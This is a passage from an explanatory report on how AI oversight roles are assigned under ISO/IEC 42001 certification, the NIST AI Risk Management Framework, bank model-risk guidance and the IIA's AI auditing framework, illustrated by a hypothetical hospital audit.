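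One year of AI-related work is little experience for assessing an organization that builds advanced models, although the certification body must also set criteria for the technical fields in each client's scope. The requirement for team leaders is even weaker for now. They normally need experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until two years after the year of publication, audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, count instead. Someone leading an AI audit in 2026 may therefore have gained their experience on information-security audits. ISO had little choice, because few auditors have experience with a new standard.

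ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to ask, before the audit, whether the client will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, because it is confidential or sensitive. The body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. A company could therefore obtain a certificate without showing the auditors its source code, if the certification body decided they did not need to see it.

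### What a certificate shows

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to the requirements, that the organization has implemented it effectively, and that it can consistently achieve the organization's stated policy and objectives. This has some value. In a certified hospital, for example, outsiders have checked that the hospital assesses risks, keeps records and follows up on problems, which many hospitals that use AI may not do.

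But the organization sets its own policy and objectives. If Hospital B had decided that missing one fracture in ten was acceptable, it could hold its certificate while using software that missed one in ten. Auditors also work from samples, so ISO warns that an audit does not guarantee complete conformity.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that an AI model is safe. ISO's drafting rules prohibit management standards from including specifications, test methods or performance levels for an organization's products, so ISO/IEC 42001 could not set a safety threshold for models. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services. Certifying a product requires a separate scheme with its own rules, though that scheme can take a management-system certificate into account.

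A company could have a very good management system and still have a dangerous model. If nobody yet knew how to remove the danger, the company could record the risk, list the controls it had tried, and have a manager accept the remaining risk. The auditors could find nothing wrong with this process.

### A certificate that leaves out training

A company's choice of scope can widen the gap between what its certificate shows and what readers assume. Suppose a company trains its own language model and sells a chat assistant built on it. Of its 900 employees, 120 run the assistant and support its customers. The company defines the scope of its AI management system as "operation and customer support of the chat assistant", which excludes the researchers who train the model.

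The assistant division now counts as the whole organization, and its head as top management. The division assesses the assistant's risks, such as wrong answers and leaks of customer data. It excludes the controls on model development and training data, and explains in its statement of applicability that it does no work on either. Its internal auditor examines how staff handle complaints and updates. The certification body samples the same activities, finds them well run, and issues a certificate.

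The auditors could still ask how the division checks the models it receives, because clause 8.1 covers products from outside the organization, and the research department is now outside it. The division might show them a test report for each new model. But the auditors would have no remit to ask the research department who approved the training run, whether anyone challenged that decision, or who could have stopped it.

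The certification body might object to the scope before it got that far. The company must consider what interested parties require when it sets the scope, and customers might reasonably care how it trained the model. In the withdrawn draft, ISO advises that a scope statement should be factual and representative and should not mislead interested parties, but this advice is for people who write standards and does not bind the company.

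The certificate would be accurate, but most people who read "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" on the company's website would think that someone had audited the whole company. A customer who wanted to know about training would have to read the scope statement, notice that it omits training, and ask the company who checks that work.

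## What roles does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework describe?

The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an organization that documents its roles, makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and has people other than a system's developers help assess the system. NIST's companion Playbook suggests considerably more, including separate managers for developers and testers, board committees for AI risk and, as one option, the three lines. Together, the two documents cover more roles than the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, but both are voluntary.

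### Outcomes and suggestions

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on January 26, 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, after developing it for 18 months with more than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is intended for organizations of all sizes and sectors that design, develop, deploy or use AI. These include both a hospital that buys X-ray software and the company that trained the software's model.

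The main part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under govern, a hospital would decide who is accountable for its X-ray software and how much risk is acceptable. Under map, it would work out which patients the software will be used on and how it could harm them. It would count missed fractures under measure and decide what to do about them under manage. Govern applies across the other three functions and contains most of the provisions on roles.

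NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories. Govern has six categories and 19 subcategories. Each subcategory is an outcome, a sentence describing a condition in an organization that manages AI risk well. None of the govern outcomes uses "shall" or "should". NIST warns that the framework is not a checklist, and an organization may select only some of the outcomes.

The Playbook adds practical advice on each outcome. For the govern outcomes, NIST gives background, suggested actions, questions an organization can answer in its documentation, and further reading, which often includes the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework. An organization can achieve an outcome without taking any of the suggested actions. People who cite "the NIST framework" for a rule about independent testers or board committees are therefore often citing a suggestion for achieving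 a voluntary outcome.

### The outcomes that concern roles

Five outcomes in the NIST framework bear most directly on who does what:

- **GOVERN 2.1:** The organization has documented roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks, and they are clear to individuals and teams throughout the organization.
- **GOVERN 2.3:** Executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" that come from developing and deploying AI systems.
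- **GOVERN 3.2:** Policies and procedures define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for overseeing AI systems and for "human-AI configurations", the arrangements in which people and AI systems work together.
- **GOVERN 4.1:** Policies and practices foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset" in the design, development, deployment and use of AI systems, in order to minimize potential harm.
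- **MEASURE 1.3:** The people involved in regularly assessing a system and updating those assessments include independent assessors, in-house experts who were not its "front-line developers", or both.

GOVERN 2.1 is close to clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires top management to assign and communicate roles. They share a weakness, because an organization can meet either one with the same person in nearly every role. At Hospital B, the radiology operations manager runs the X-ray software, assesses its effects on patients and reports on how well the hospital manages it. If the hospital documented this arrangement clearly, it would achieve GOVERN 2.1.

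Hospital B would have more trouble meeting GOVERN 2.3, which makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 lets "designated management" accept whatever risk remains, and at Hospital B that was the head of radiology. According to NIST's Playbook, senior leaders should know about the risks, affirm how much risk the organization will accept, and be responsible for managing it. Some organizations also give a designated officer the authority, staff and budget to look after all of their AI systems. The hospital's chief executive could still let the head of radiology make the decision, but she would remain responsible if it went wrong.

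NIST is less definite about who decides how much risk is acceptable. The framework says that "governing authorities" can determine the policies that direct risk tolerance, while the Playbook suggests that management declare that tolerance. A hospital could reasonably have its trustees set a broad limit and its executives translate it into a limit for each system. If the trustees set no limit, however, the executives can set the one they will later be judged against.

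GOVERN 3.2 mainly covers people who oversee AI systems, such as a radiologist who checks the software's reading of a scan. NIST wants organizations to distinguish these overseers from ordinary users, and suggests proficiency standards for both. The distinction is useful because a radiologist who does not know that checking the software is her job will probably check it less carefully. But GOVERN 3.2 does not give anyone the job of questioning the managers who chose the software and decided how many scans she has to read in an hour.

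MEASURE 1.3 is the only one of the five that directly concerns the independence of assessors, and its wording suits companies that build AI better than those that buy it. At the company that makes the X-ray software, the engineers who trained the model could not be the only people assessing it. Nobody at Hospital B developed the software, so the operations manager who runs it every day counts as an internal expert who was not a front-line developer. The hospital would achieve the outcome even if he assessed his own work.

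Even for a developer, MEASURE 1.3 sets a fairly low bar. A researcher on a neighbouring team who reports to the same director and whose bonus depends on the same launch would qualify, because she was not a front-line developer. She also only has to be "involved", so the developers could still design the assessment, run it and write the conclusions.

The second half of the outcome adds domain experts, users, people outside the team and affected communities, whom the organization consults as necessary given its own risk tolerance. A company willing to take more risk can therefore justify consulting fewer people, though greater risk is arguably a reason to consult more.

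### Where the three lines appear

The Playbook discusses the three lines in its background to GOVERN 4.1, the outcome about culture. NIST notes that organizations in some industries have three or more "lines of defense", with separate teams accountable for different functions, such as development, risk management and auditing. The phrase "lines of defense" comes from the older name for the Three Lines Model. NIST adds that the traditional form may be "impractical for smaller organizations", and that their leaders can build a strong risk culture by other means, such as effective challenge.

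NIST describes the three lines as separate teams, whereas the IIA treats them as roles that one person can combine. Neither version gives a clinic with two doctors much independence, because the clinic cannot form three teams, and a doctor who combines the roles would be checking her own judgment. The clinic would do better to have the other doctor question her decisions and to agree in advance that he can overrule her.

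The background passage presents effective challenge as an alternative to the three lines, but the suggested actions for GOVERN 4.1 present it as their purpose. There, NIST suggests policies that promote effective challenge through mechanisms such as the three lines, model audits or red-teaming. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or stressing a system to find out how it fails, and NIST expects red teams to consist of outside experts or staff who are independent of the people working on the system. Treating effective challenge as the purpose makes more sense, because a company could set up three teams and still have nobody who can get a bad decision changed, while a much smaller company could manage it with one persistent engineer who has enough influence.

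NIST also suggests involving legal, compliance and risk-management staff from the start of design. These are typical second-line functions. If they first see a system the week before launch, most of the decisions they might have questioned are already hard to reverse.

In its advice on GOVERN 2.1, NIST notes that in some organizations testers are independent of developers and report through the risk-management function or directly to executives. NIST thinks this may help counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because one has already invested a lot in it) and make risk staff harder to bypass. It also suggests putting development and testing under separate management, so that testers can independently correct the course of a project.

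Suppose a company's testers find that a new model sometimes reveals personal data. If the testers and developers share a manager, the testers have to report the problem to the person who promised to launch next week. Having them report first to a separate manager who made no such promise seems clearly better, but this separation works only up to the level where the two reporting lines meet. If both managers report to the head of product, the head of product has to choose between launching on time and acting on the finding. NIST does not suggest how high up the separation should go.

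The same suggestions list twelve kinds of position whose roles in managing AI risk an organization should define. They include boards of directors or advisory committees, AI audit functions, impact assessment and "oversight functions", alongside design, development and product management. ISO/IEC's advice on assigning roles also has a list of twelve, but it leaves out independent review. NIST also suggests, under GOVERN 2.3, that organizations can set up board committees for AI risk and connect the committees' work to risk management across the organization.

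Someone familiar with the Three Lines Model could find all of its parts in that list, but the list does not cover how they are arranged. It leaves open what an AI audit function would examine, who would appoint its head, and whether it would report to the board. An audit team that reported only to the head of AI development would fit poorly with NIST's advice to prevent conflicts of interest, but it would still be an AI audit function. An organization that wanted a third line as the IIA defines it would need to use the IIA's guidance.

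Several passages in NIST's framework and its Playbook deal with the power to stop work. Once an organization has mapped a system's risks, it should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. If measurements later reveal a conflict, for example between accuracy and privacy, the framework's options for management include removing the system from development or use. The Playbook suggests policies for approving and rejecting systems, and for retiring a system early if the organization cannot reasonably reduce its risks.

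Each organization chooses who makes these decisions. The Playbook asks who would receive and investigate a concern that an AI system no longer meets the organization's ethical standards, and whether those people have "authority to modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI". To answer, Hospital B would have to write down that only the head of radiology can switch the software off. Writing this down would not change who has that authority, but the trustees might notice the arrangement for the first time.

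### Where effective challenge comes from

The idea of effective challenge comes from banking. Banks use statistical models for decisions such as whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses, and a faulty model can lose them a lot of money. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which also supervises banks, issued guidance on this risk in a letter known as SR 11-7. NIST cites the letter repeatedly in the Playbook, including under GOVERN 2.1, 2.3 and 4.1.

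In the letter, the Federal Reserve called effective challenge a guiding principle of the guidance and defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence ...".

A reviewer needs competence, influence and a reason to speak up. Suppose a bank's lending team builds a model to predict which borrowers will default, using data from ten good years. The reviewer needs competence to notice that the data contain no recession, and influence to get the lending team to act on the problem. She also needs a reason to raise it. If her bonus depends on how many models she approves each quarter, she may decide that the data are adequate.

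The Playbook calls effective challenge a "culture-based practice" that encourages experts with authority and stature to question important decisions about design and implementation. This description keeps competence and influence but omits incentives and objectivity. NIST partly addresses these elsewhere by suggesting policies to prevent conflicts of interest and counteract market incentives. But an organization that read only the passage on effective challenge could conclude that a senior developer is well placed to challenge his own project, since he is an expert and people listen to him.

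On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced SR 11-7. The new letter, SR 26-2, contains the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that the three agencies rescinded the earlier guidance the same day. In July 2026 the Playbook still listed SR 11-7 among its references, without mentioning the replacement.

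The Federal Reserve kept effective challenge but reworded its definition. The people who provide it now need expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence to bring about change. They provide it throughout a model's life, from development to monitoring. Independence has replaced incentives in the definition, although the guidance separately mentions misaligned incentives between the groups that develop and validate models as a possible conflict of interest. For someone designing roles, independence is probably easier to check than incentives, because an organization chart shows whom a reviewer reports to but not how her bonus is set.

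In other respects the new guidance is less demanding about how a bank is organized. The regulators say that the quality of validation, or checking whether a model performs as expected, depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A bank may also use a model before validating it if, for example, the business need is urgent, as long as it gives more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use. This is in tension with NIST's suggestion to separate the management of development and testing. The regulators are right that a separate team can do a poor review. But before a review, a bank has little evidence of how rigorous it will be apart from who the reviewers are and whom they answer to.

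The guidance separates the second and third lines. Where internal audit has a role in managing model risk, it evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether the bank follows its own policies. It generally does not repeat the development or validation work.

The regulators also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. Supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

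The regulators' guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because both are new and changing quickly. A bank's other risk-management practices should determine how it controls them. The guidance does cover other AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. So the best-known official account of effective challenge does not currently cover the kind of AI that frontier developers mostly build.

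The OCC has filled part of this gap for banks. OCC (2026) sets out a framework for examiners evaluating how banks use "super intelligence", including agentic systems, in activities such as lending, payments and fraud detection. One of its 16 components is internal audit and independent challenge, and another extends model risk management. The framework concerns banks as users of these systems, so it does not specify who should challenge decisions at the companies that train the models.

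### The Generative AI Profile and the pending revision

On July 26, 2024, NIST released the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST intends this one to help organizations identify risks unique to generative AI, and proposes actions for managing them that organizations can match to their own goals and priorities. These proposals create no duties, including on roles and oversight, so the profile does not require a company that trains a chat assistant to appoint an independent evaluator or anyone else.

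Other documents cover the most capable models in more detail, including a NIST draft on preventing their misuse and profiles by outside researchers that adapt the framework to frontier models. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, which it addresses to the operators of that infrastructure.

NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST, the White House instructed it in the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

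By February 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, was preparing what several trade associations called "targeted modifications" to the framework. The American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the department to preserve its core structure and functions (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework*, 2026). They praised the framework as robust, flexible, voluntary and risk-based, and pointed out that companies had invested heavily in using it. Their letter is good evidence that businesses find the framework convenient, but much weaker evidence that its provisions on roles improve decisions, since a company can like a voluntary framework because it can ignore the parts it finds inconvenient.

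On July 27, 2026, the Playbook page still carried a notice that NIST was updating version 1.0 of the framework and would update the Playbook afterwards. As of November 19, there was no announcement of a draft on the NIST program page that lists the framework's team among its contacts, though one may have been published elsewhere. Following an executive order of September 29, 2026, NIST is adopting the term "super intelligence" in its communications, and the program page now uses it in most places where one would expect "AI".

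In October, NIST published a draft on a related subject, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026). It explains how organizations can add their records of technology risks to the overall picture of risk that senior leaders use. This could help a company bring AI risks to its executives' attention, but the draft builds on NIST's cybersecurity framework and does not revise its AI framework.

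Most of the provisions on roles (GOVERN 2.1, 2.3 and 4.1 and MEASURE 1.3) do not mention any of the subjects that the Action Plan tells NIST to remove. GOVERN 3.2 is more likely to be affected because the heading of its category gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", although its own text is about overseeing AI systems. NIST could delete the heading and move the provision, and organizations that cite GOVERN 3.2 in their policies would then need to update the number.

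## What does the internal auditors' AI framework ask of boards, managers and auditors?

The IIA's AI auditing framework explains what an AI audit function should examine and how its work relates to other roles in the organization, which NIST leaves open. The IIA expects boards to oversee the organization's AI strategy, managers to be responsible for AI projects and their controls, and internal auditors to advise on these arrangements or give assurance about them. But the IIA wrote the framework for internal auditors, who do not have to follow it, and directors and managers may never read it.

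### The 2017 and 2024 editions

The first version, from 2017, had three components: AI strategy, governance and the "human factor", meaning the risk that human error spoils the results. Under these were seven elements: cyber resilience, AI competencies, data quality, data architecture and infrastructure, measuring performance, ethics, and the "black box", meaning the inner workings of AI that people cannot readily see.

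The IIA suggested audit objectives and some procedures for each element. To give assurance that a system was free of unintended bias, an auditor would compare its actual results with the intended ones and, if they differed, work out whether bias was the cause. This test could miss bias in a system that did what its owners intended, if they had never thought about fairness when they set the goal.

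The 2017 advice on roles was sensible. It said auditors could advise on how to set performance measures for AI but must not set or own the measures themselves. They should also give assurance over the first line's controls and the second line's oversight. But the only procedure listed for that task was to "embrace robotics and other forms of AI" when carrying out audits, which does not help an auditor assess whether a risk manager is doing her job.

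IIA Netherlands' *An Updated Auditing Framework for the Ever-Changing World of AI* (2024) is dated January 4, 2024, so an update to the framework was available by then. The current edition dates from September 2024. The English text is for members only. The details of the 2024 edition given here come from the IIA's full Portuguese translation, *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial*, which is open to everyone on the Institute's website.

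The edition has four parts. Part 1 covers the history and uses of AI, and Part 2 helps auditors find out how their organization uses it. Part 3 is the framework itself, with three domains that follow the Three Lines Model: governance, management (the first and second lines) and internal audit. Part 4 contains a checklist and a glossary. In August 2026 IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced supporting tools, including questionnaires for management, risk managers, audit committees and boards. These may help the framework reach more of the people whose work it describes.

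### What the IIA expects of boards

Under the governance domain, the governing body oversees how management plans and runs AI. The IIA singles out two tasks: judging how well the organization manages its AI, and whether the organization is meeting its strategic goals in a way that fits its values. A main concern is whether the organization is using AI without causing harm.

The AI strategy should answer basic questions, such as why the organization is using AI, and set measurable goals. It should also match the organization's general attitude to risk. If Hospital B's trustees require two signatures before anyone changes a patient's dose, they would struggle to justify a plan to let software clear X-rays without a doctor looking at them.

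The IIA is vaguer about what the board decides. It considers board involvement likely, given how much AI could change a business. Under its checklist, the organization formally communicates the strategic plan to the board, gives it regular updates in clear language, and involves it in the approach to AI risk. The checklist does not cover whether the board approved the plan or set a limit on risk, so a board could do reasonably well on it by hearing one presentation a year and asking a few questions. ISO/IEC 38507, the international guidance for directors, gives the board the firmer role of directing the use of AI.

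### What it expects of managers

The first line builds the controls. These are the main ones that the IIA describes:

- An executive owns the organization's AI work, with input from the rest of senior management.
- A policy sets out acceptable uses of AI, and staff need formal approval for a new use.
- Contracts with suppliers include a right to audit, and managers obtain independent reports on suppliers' controls where these exist.
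- Only people working on a project have access to it, and nobody holds incompatible duties. A database administrator who looks after the data, for example, should not be able to alter the algorithm that processes them.
- Project teams test a system before launch and consider continuous testing afterwards, because its results change with the data it receives.
- Managers report to executives and the board on progress, but also on bad results, such as ethical concerns or leaks of confidential information.

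The IIA also recommends an AI leadership team, which it places in the first line. The team should include managers of AI or data science, the head of information security, and people from IT, legal, finance, risk management and compliance. The organization should also consider adding internal auditors, as long as this does not compromise their independence, so a single committee could contain all three lines.

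Like NIST's advice to involve them from the start, this gives risk staff a chance to change projects early. But if the committee approves projects jointly, the risk manager shares responsibility for decisions she is supposed to challenge. The hospital could reduce the problem by recording her opinion before the committee decides and sending it to the trustees if the committee goes against it.

The second line, mostly enterprise risk management and compliance, helps to identify risks and monitor problems with controls. For each risk, the organization first estimates the impact and likelihood without any controls, which gives the inherent risk. It then considers how well the controls work, which gives the residual risk. It can respond by treating, tolerating, transferring or terminating the risk. (The Portuguese table calls the first of these "ameaça", or "threat", which is presumably a slip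 for "treat".)

If the risk managers conclude that the residual risk is still too high, the organization has to decide what to do. The IIA does not specify who makes that decision. One option is to terminate the risk, which can mean abandoning the project, but here too the second line has no veto.

The IIA's advice on black boxes also gives risk managers and auditors overlapping roles. If a supplier will not explain what data it used to train its software, the IIA says both should record the gap, keep the board informed about its possible effects, and suggest ways to reduce the risk. In the IIA's example, biased results later appear, the auditors tell the board, and the organization moves to a supplier with better documentation. These are good steps for a customer, but auditors who take them alongside the risk managers are poorly placed to judge afterwards whether the risk managers carried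 them out well.

### What it expects of auditors

Internal auditors use the first two domains as a description of good practice. They can advise the organization on how to move towards it, or assess the organization's progress. The IIA expects organizations new to AI to want mostly advice, and more experienced ones to want assurance.

The IIA expects that auditors will probably be able to give only limited assurance about AI, because the technology is complex and changing quickly, few tools or accepted methods exist for auditing it, and training is scarce.

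The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the profession's mandatory rules, in force since January 2025, also distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. The level depends on the nature, timing and extent of the auditor's work. After a short review, the hospital's auditor might report only that she had found no sign of failing controls. To give reasonable assurance that the controls work, she would have to test much more, and even then her conclusion would be highly probable, not certain.

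An auditor may never fully understand how a model produces its results. The IIA instead asks auditors mainly to assess what the organization does to make the input data accurate and to understand how it examines the output. This is reasonable for X-ray software, because doctors can usually establish later whether a bone was broken. It works less well for a chatbot that summarizes 300-page patient records if nobody has time to check the summaries against the records.

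### An audit at Hospital B

Suppose Hospital B sets up a small internal audit department whose head reports to the trustees. Following Part 2 of the framework, she first reads the hospital's policies, strategic plan and recent board papers. She then asks "How is AI being used?", which the IIA considers a simple and effective opening question.

She will probably have to ask several people, because many organizations do not manage AI centrally or even agree on how to define it. She starts with the IT department because Hospital B buys its AI; in an organization that builds AI, she would start with the data science team. The IT department tells her about the X-ray software and a program that predicts missed appointments. On the wards, she learns that some doctors also use a public chatbot to draft discharge letters.

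The IIA advises auditors to review an inventory of AI uses with management, or help to create one. It should cover the purpose of each system, its users, the people who manage and oversee it, the tools involved and the risks. Part of Hospital B's might look like this:

| System | Purpose | Users | Manager | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray software | Put scans in order of urgency | Radiologists | Radiology operations manager | Radiology operations manager |
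| Appointment predictor | Predict which patients will not come | Booking clerks | Head of outpatients | IT department |
| Public chatbot | Draft discharge letters | Some ward doctors | Nobody | Nobody |

The inventory confirms that the operations manager oversees his own work. It also reveals that patients' details may be going into a chatbot that nobody at the hospital manages.

The auditor then talks to the executives. The IIA suggests asking whether the organization has an AI strategy, whether executives have determined who is responsible for managing AI risk, and how they involve the board. At Hospital B, the finance director thinks the IT director is responsible for AI risk, while the IT director thinks it is the head of radiology. The auditor can tell management about this without waiting for a formal audit.

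For her first assurance engagement, she chooses the X-ray software, because its mistakes can injure people. She needs criteria, so she takes the hospital's own policy and its limit on missed fractures. She then plans her tests, using the checklist in Part 4. The checklist has a blank column for results but leaves the choice of evidence to the auditor. For four of its items, she might proceed as follows:

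| Checklist item | Evidence to request | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Define which executives oversee AI initiatives | The letter of appointment and the minutes of decisions the executive has made | The executive has never discussed the software with anyone |
| Keep access in proportion to people's duties | A list of accounts and permissions, the current staff list, and a log of changed settings | The operations manager can make the software less sensitive without anyone's approval |
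| Test whether the AI works as intended, before and after it goes live | The test plan, results on the hospital's own scans, and the dates of software updates | The hospital tested the software once, and the supplier has updated it four times since |
| Make sure that reports disclose unintended or negative results | A year of complaints and incident records, and every report to the trustees from that year | The records contain eleven missed fractures, and the reports mention two |

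For the last item, the auditor should start from the incidents and look for them in the reports. If she started from the reports, she could confirm that the two fractures they mention happened, but she would not discover the nine they leave out.

She reports her conclusions to management and the trustees, and might recommend that a second person approve any change to the software's sensitivity.

Many items in the checklist are worded as instructions to managers, such as to develop a policy on acceptable use, so an auditor has to treat them as things to check. Another item is to make sure that the Three Lines Model is in place and includes AI. An auditor who followed this item literally would be using the model as a benchmark, which the Society for Corporate Governance had worried people would do. However, the IIA tells auditors to adapt the checklist to their organization.

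### Advising on a control and auditing it

Suppose the auditor recommends that the operations manager retest the software after every update, and suggests how many scans to use. If he considers her suggestion and writes the procedure himself, she has given advice. If she writes the procedure, chooses the pass mark and signs off the first results, she has taken on part of his job.

Whether an internal auditor wrote and ran a procedure or only advised on it affects who can audit it later. The IIA's Standard 2.2 makes the rule against auditing one's own work more specific by presuming that anyone who was responsible for an activity within the past 12 months lacks objectivity about it. An auditor who wrote and ran the procedure in that period therefore cannot audit it. If she only gave advice, her department may still do the audit, but its head must confirm that the nature of the advice does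 not impair objectivity and must choose the staff accordingly. The sensible choice would be a colleague who was not involved in the advice.

Some guidance encourages auditors to come close to the limit of their advisory role. Chartered IIA's *Artificial Intelligence and Internal Audit* (2025), based on a discussion among audit leaders held by the British institute and the software company Diligent, recommends that auditors engage the second line to "co-develop" AI policies, controls and monitoring. The Standards allow auditors to advise on the design of controls, and early advice can prevent expensive mistakes. But if a department with two auditors helps develop every AI control, it will soon have nobody who can audit those controls independently.

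Committee membership raises a similar difficulty. *The Catalyst for Strong AI Governance*, a sponsored IIA article that the IIA does not class as formal guidance, describes The ODP Corporation, where the chief audit executive sits on the AI governance committee. An audit manager there says this helps ensure that the right groups take part and keeps internal audit up to date. These are good reasons for an auditor to attend, but not necessarily to vote. An auditor without a vote would hear the same discussion and could more easily criticize the outcome later.

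The Standards also require the chief audit executive to confirm to the board, at least once a year, that internal audit is independent, and to disclose any incidents that may have impaired its independence. If the executive has a continuing role outside auditing, such as running AI risk management, the internal audit charter must describe the role and its safeguards, and someone else, such as an outside provider that reports independently to the board, must provide assurance over that area.

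If the head of audit ran AI risk for six months while the hospital recruited someone, an independent third party would have to provide assurance over that work for those six months and the following 12. During that time, she would also need a plan for handing the work over to management.

The IIA also warns that a head of audit's independence may be impaired if she reports to the finance director on administrative matters and audits the treasury department, which he manages. By the same reasoning, a head of audit who reports to the chief technology officer should not supervise audits of the AI systems that he runs.

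Pay can also affect objectivity. The IIA advises against judging auditors by the number of problems they find or by the revenue growth of the activity they audit. This non-binding advice partly restores the attention to incentives that the Federal Reserve dropped from its definition of effective challenge.

### Do internal auditors have the skills?

An auditor's independence is of little use if she cannot understand the answers to her questions. The IIA's Standard 3.1 requires auditors to take on only work for which they have or can attain the necessary competencies. The chief audit executive must make sure that the department has or obtains the skills to provide the services in its charter. If the hospital's auditor cannot tell whether 200 scans are enough to test the software, she has to learn, find someone who knows, or leave the question out of the audit and tell the trustees that she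 did.

Chambers (2026), in *Focus on the Future*, reports that only 28% of respondents to a 2025 survey were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. The survey covered 213 people who work in internal audit in North America and Europe. The software company Optro commissioned it and recruited self-selected respondents from a panel of its own customers. The report calls the respondents leaders, although 14% were in practitioner or operational roles.

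The figure may be too high, because customers of a software company may be more comfortable with technology than most auditors are. But a company that sells AI tools to auditors also has an interest in showing that they are falling behind, which could bias the figure downward. Confidence is also only a rough guide to skill, since someone who has never audited an AI system may not know what they would get wrong. Still, it is unlikely that most internal audit departments are good at auditing AI but unaware of it.

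The same survey found that 63% of organizations had not defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI. This could be as large an obstacle as the lack of skill, because even a skilled auditor cannot give assurance without criteria to audit against.

In a larger survey of more than 370 senior audit leaders in North America, whose results the IIA (2026) announced in February, only four in ten thought their departments were adequately prepared to detect or respond to fraud that uses AI. This suggests a general lack of preparation, but it does not measure the ability to audit AI. An auditor might be good at spotting a cloned voice that asks the finance office for money and still be unable to judge the hospital's own software.

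The most common reply is training. Bloomberg Law's *Internal Auditors Say Companies Not Ready for AI-Enabled Fraud* (2026) quotes the fraud survey's advice to draw on AI knowledge elsewhere in the organization and use it to determine where staff need training. This costs little, but the people who know most about a system are often those who run it. At Hospital B, the auditor would learn about the X-ray software from the operations manager. Chambers suggests that auditors work with IT and data science teams to create governance and assurance frameworks, which would teach the auditors a lot but could leave them auditing their own work.

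Another reply is co-sourcing, in which an outside firm does part of the internal audit work. Chartered IIA's paper describes an insurer with 700 employees, two internal auditors and some co-sourced help. The auditors set up an AI assistant to help them plan audits, but its answers often missed internal information or contained false information until they gave it a few specific folders to search. They were using AI rather than auditing it, but auditors who have seen such errors in their own assistant will probably ask harder questions about how other departments test theirs.

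The IIA accepts that auditors may need to hire outside specialists for the most technical work, such as deciphering algorithms. The auditor still has to know what to ask them. If she asks whether the software's code matches its documentation, she may pay for a correct answer that doesn't show whether the software misses fractures.

All of this costs money, and the small departments that are most likely to need outside help with AI often have the least to spend on it. The IIA's *2026 Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) reports that more North American organizations cut their internal audit budgets and staff in 2025 than in the year before. The survey covered 373 heads of internal audit, 84% of them in the United States, according to the IIA's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More with Less* (2026). In Chambers' survey, 43% reported unchanged budgets and 18% reported cuts.

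### Why auditing AI is still optional

The IIA's Topical Requirements set minimum audit coverage for particular subjects. Auditors must apply them when they give assurance on a risk that their own assessment has identified as critical. KPMG's *IIA Topical Requirements for Internal Auditing* (2026) lists three. The one on cybersecurity took effect on February 5, 2026, and those on third parties and organizational behavior follow later in the year. There is no requirement on AI itself, but the hospital's auditor may have to apply the one on third parties to the company that supplies the X-ray software.

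In *Topical Requirements Raise the Standard*, Seeuws and Stroebel Powers (2025), who work on standards and professional practice at the IIA, say this is because people do not yet agree on how organizations should govern and control AI. For now, they consider guidance and education more appropriate.

ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage IT, has since updated its framework for IT auditors. ISACA says the update introduces new terminology and examples and widens the scope to include emerging technologies. The framework covers how IT auditors do their work, so it supplements the IIA's division of roles.

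COSO, a group of accounting and auditing associations that includes the IIA, published guidance on generative AI on February 23, 2026. The guidance applies the five components of COSO's framework for internal control: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Unlike the IIA's domains, which divide the work by who does it, these components divide it by type. A company could use both, and the IIA names COSO's framework as one managers can use to assess their controls.

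AI governance is probably no longer too new for established control frameworks, as Shadow AI Watch (2026), a website on AI governance, concludes from COSO's guidance. But this does not refute the IIA's argument, because organizations can apply a general framework to AI long before auditors agree on which checks every AI audit must include. Until they agree, one auditor can test the X-ray software on hundreds of scans while another mostly reads the hospital's policies, and no AI-specific requirement will oblige the second to do more.

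## How do government auditors check who answers for an AI system?

Government auditors collect the documents that assign responsibility for an AI system, judge whether the arrangement could work, and ask the people involved whether they understand it. Documents alone can mislead, because a public body may have an accountable official, several committees and an ethics panel while nobody regularly checks whether its AI models still work. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) reports a situation close to this.

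### An auditor from outside

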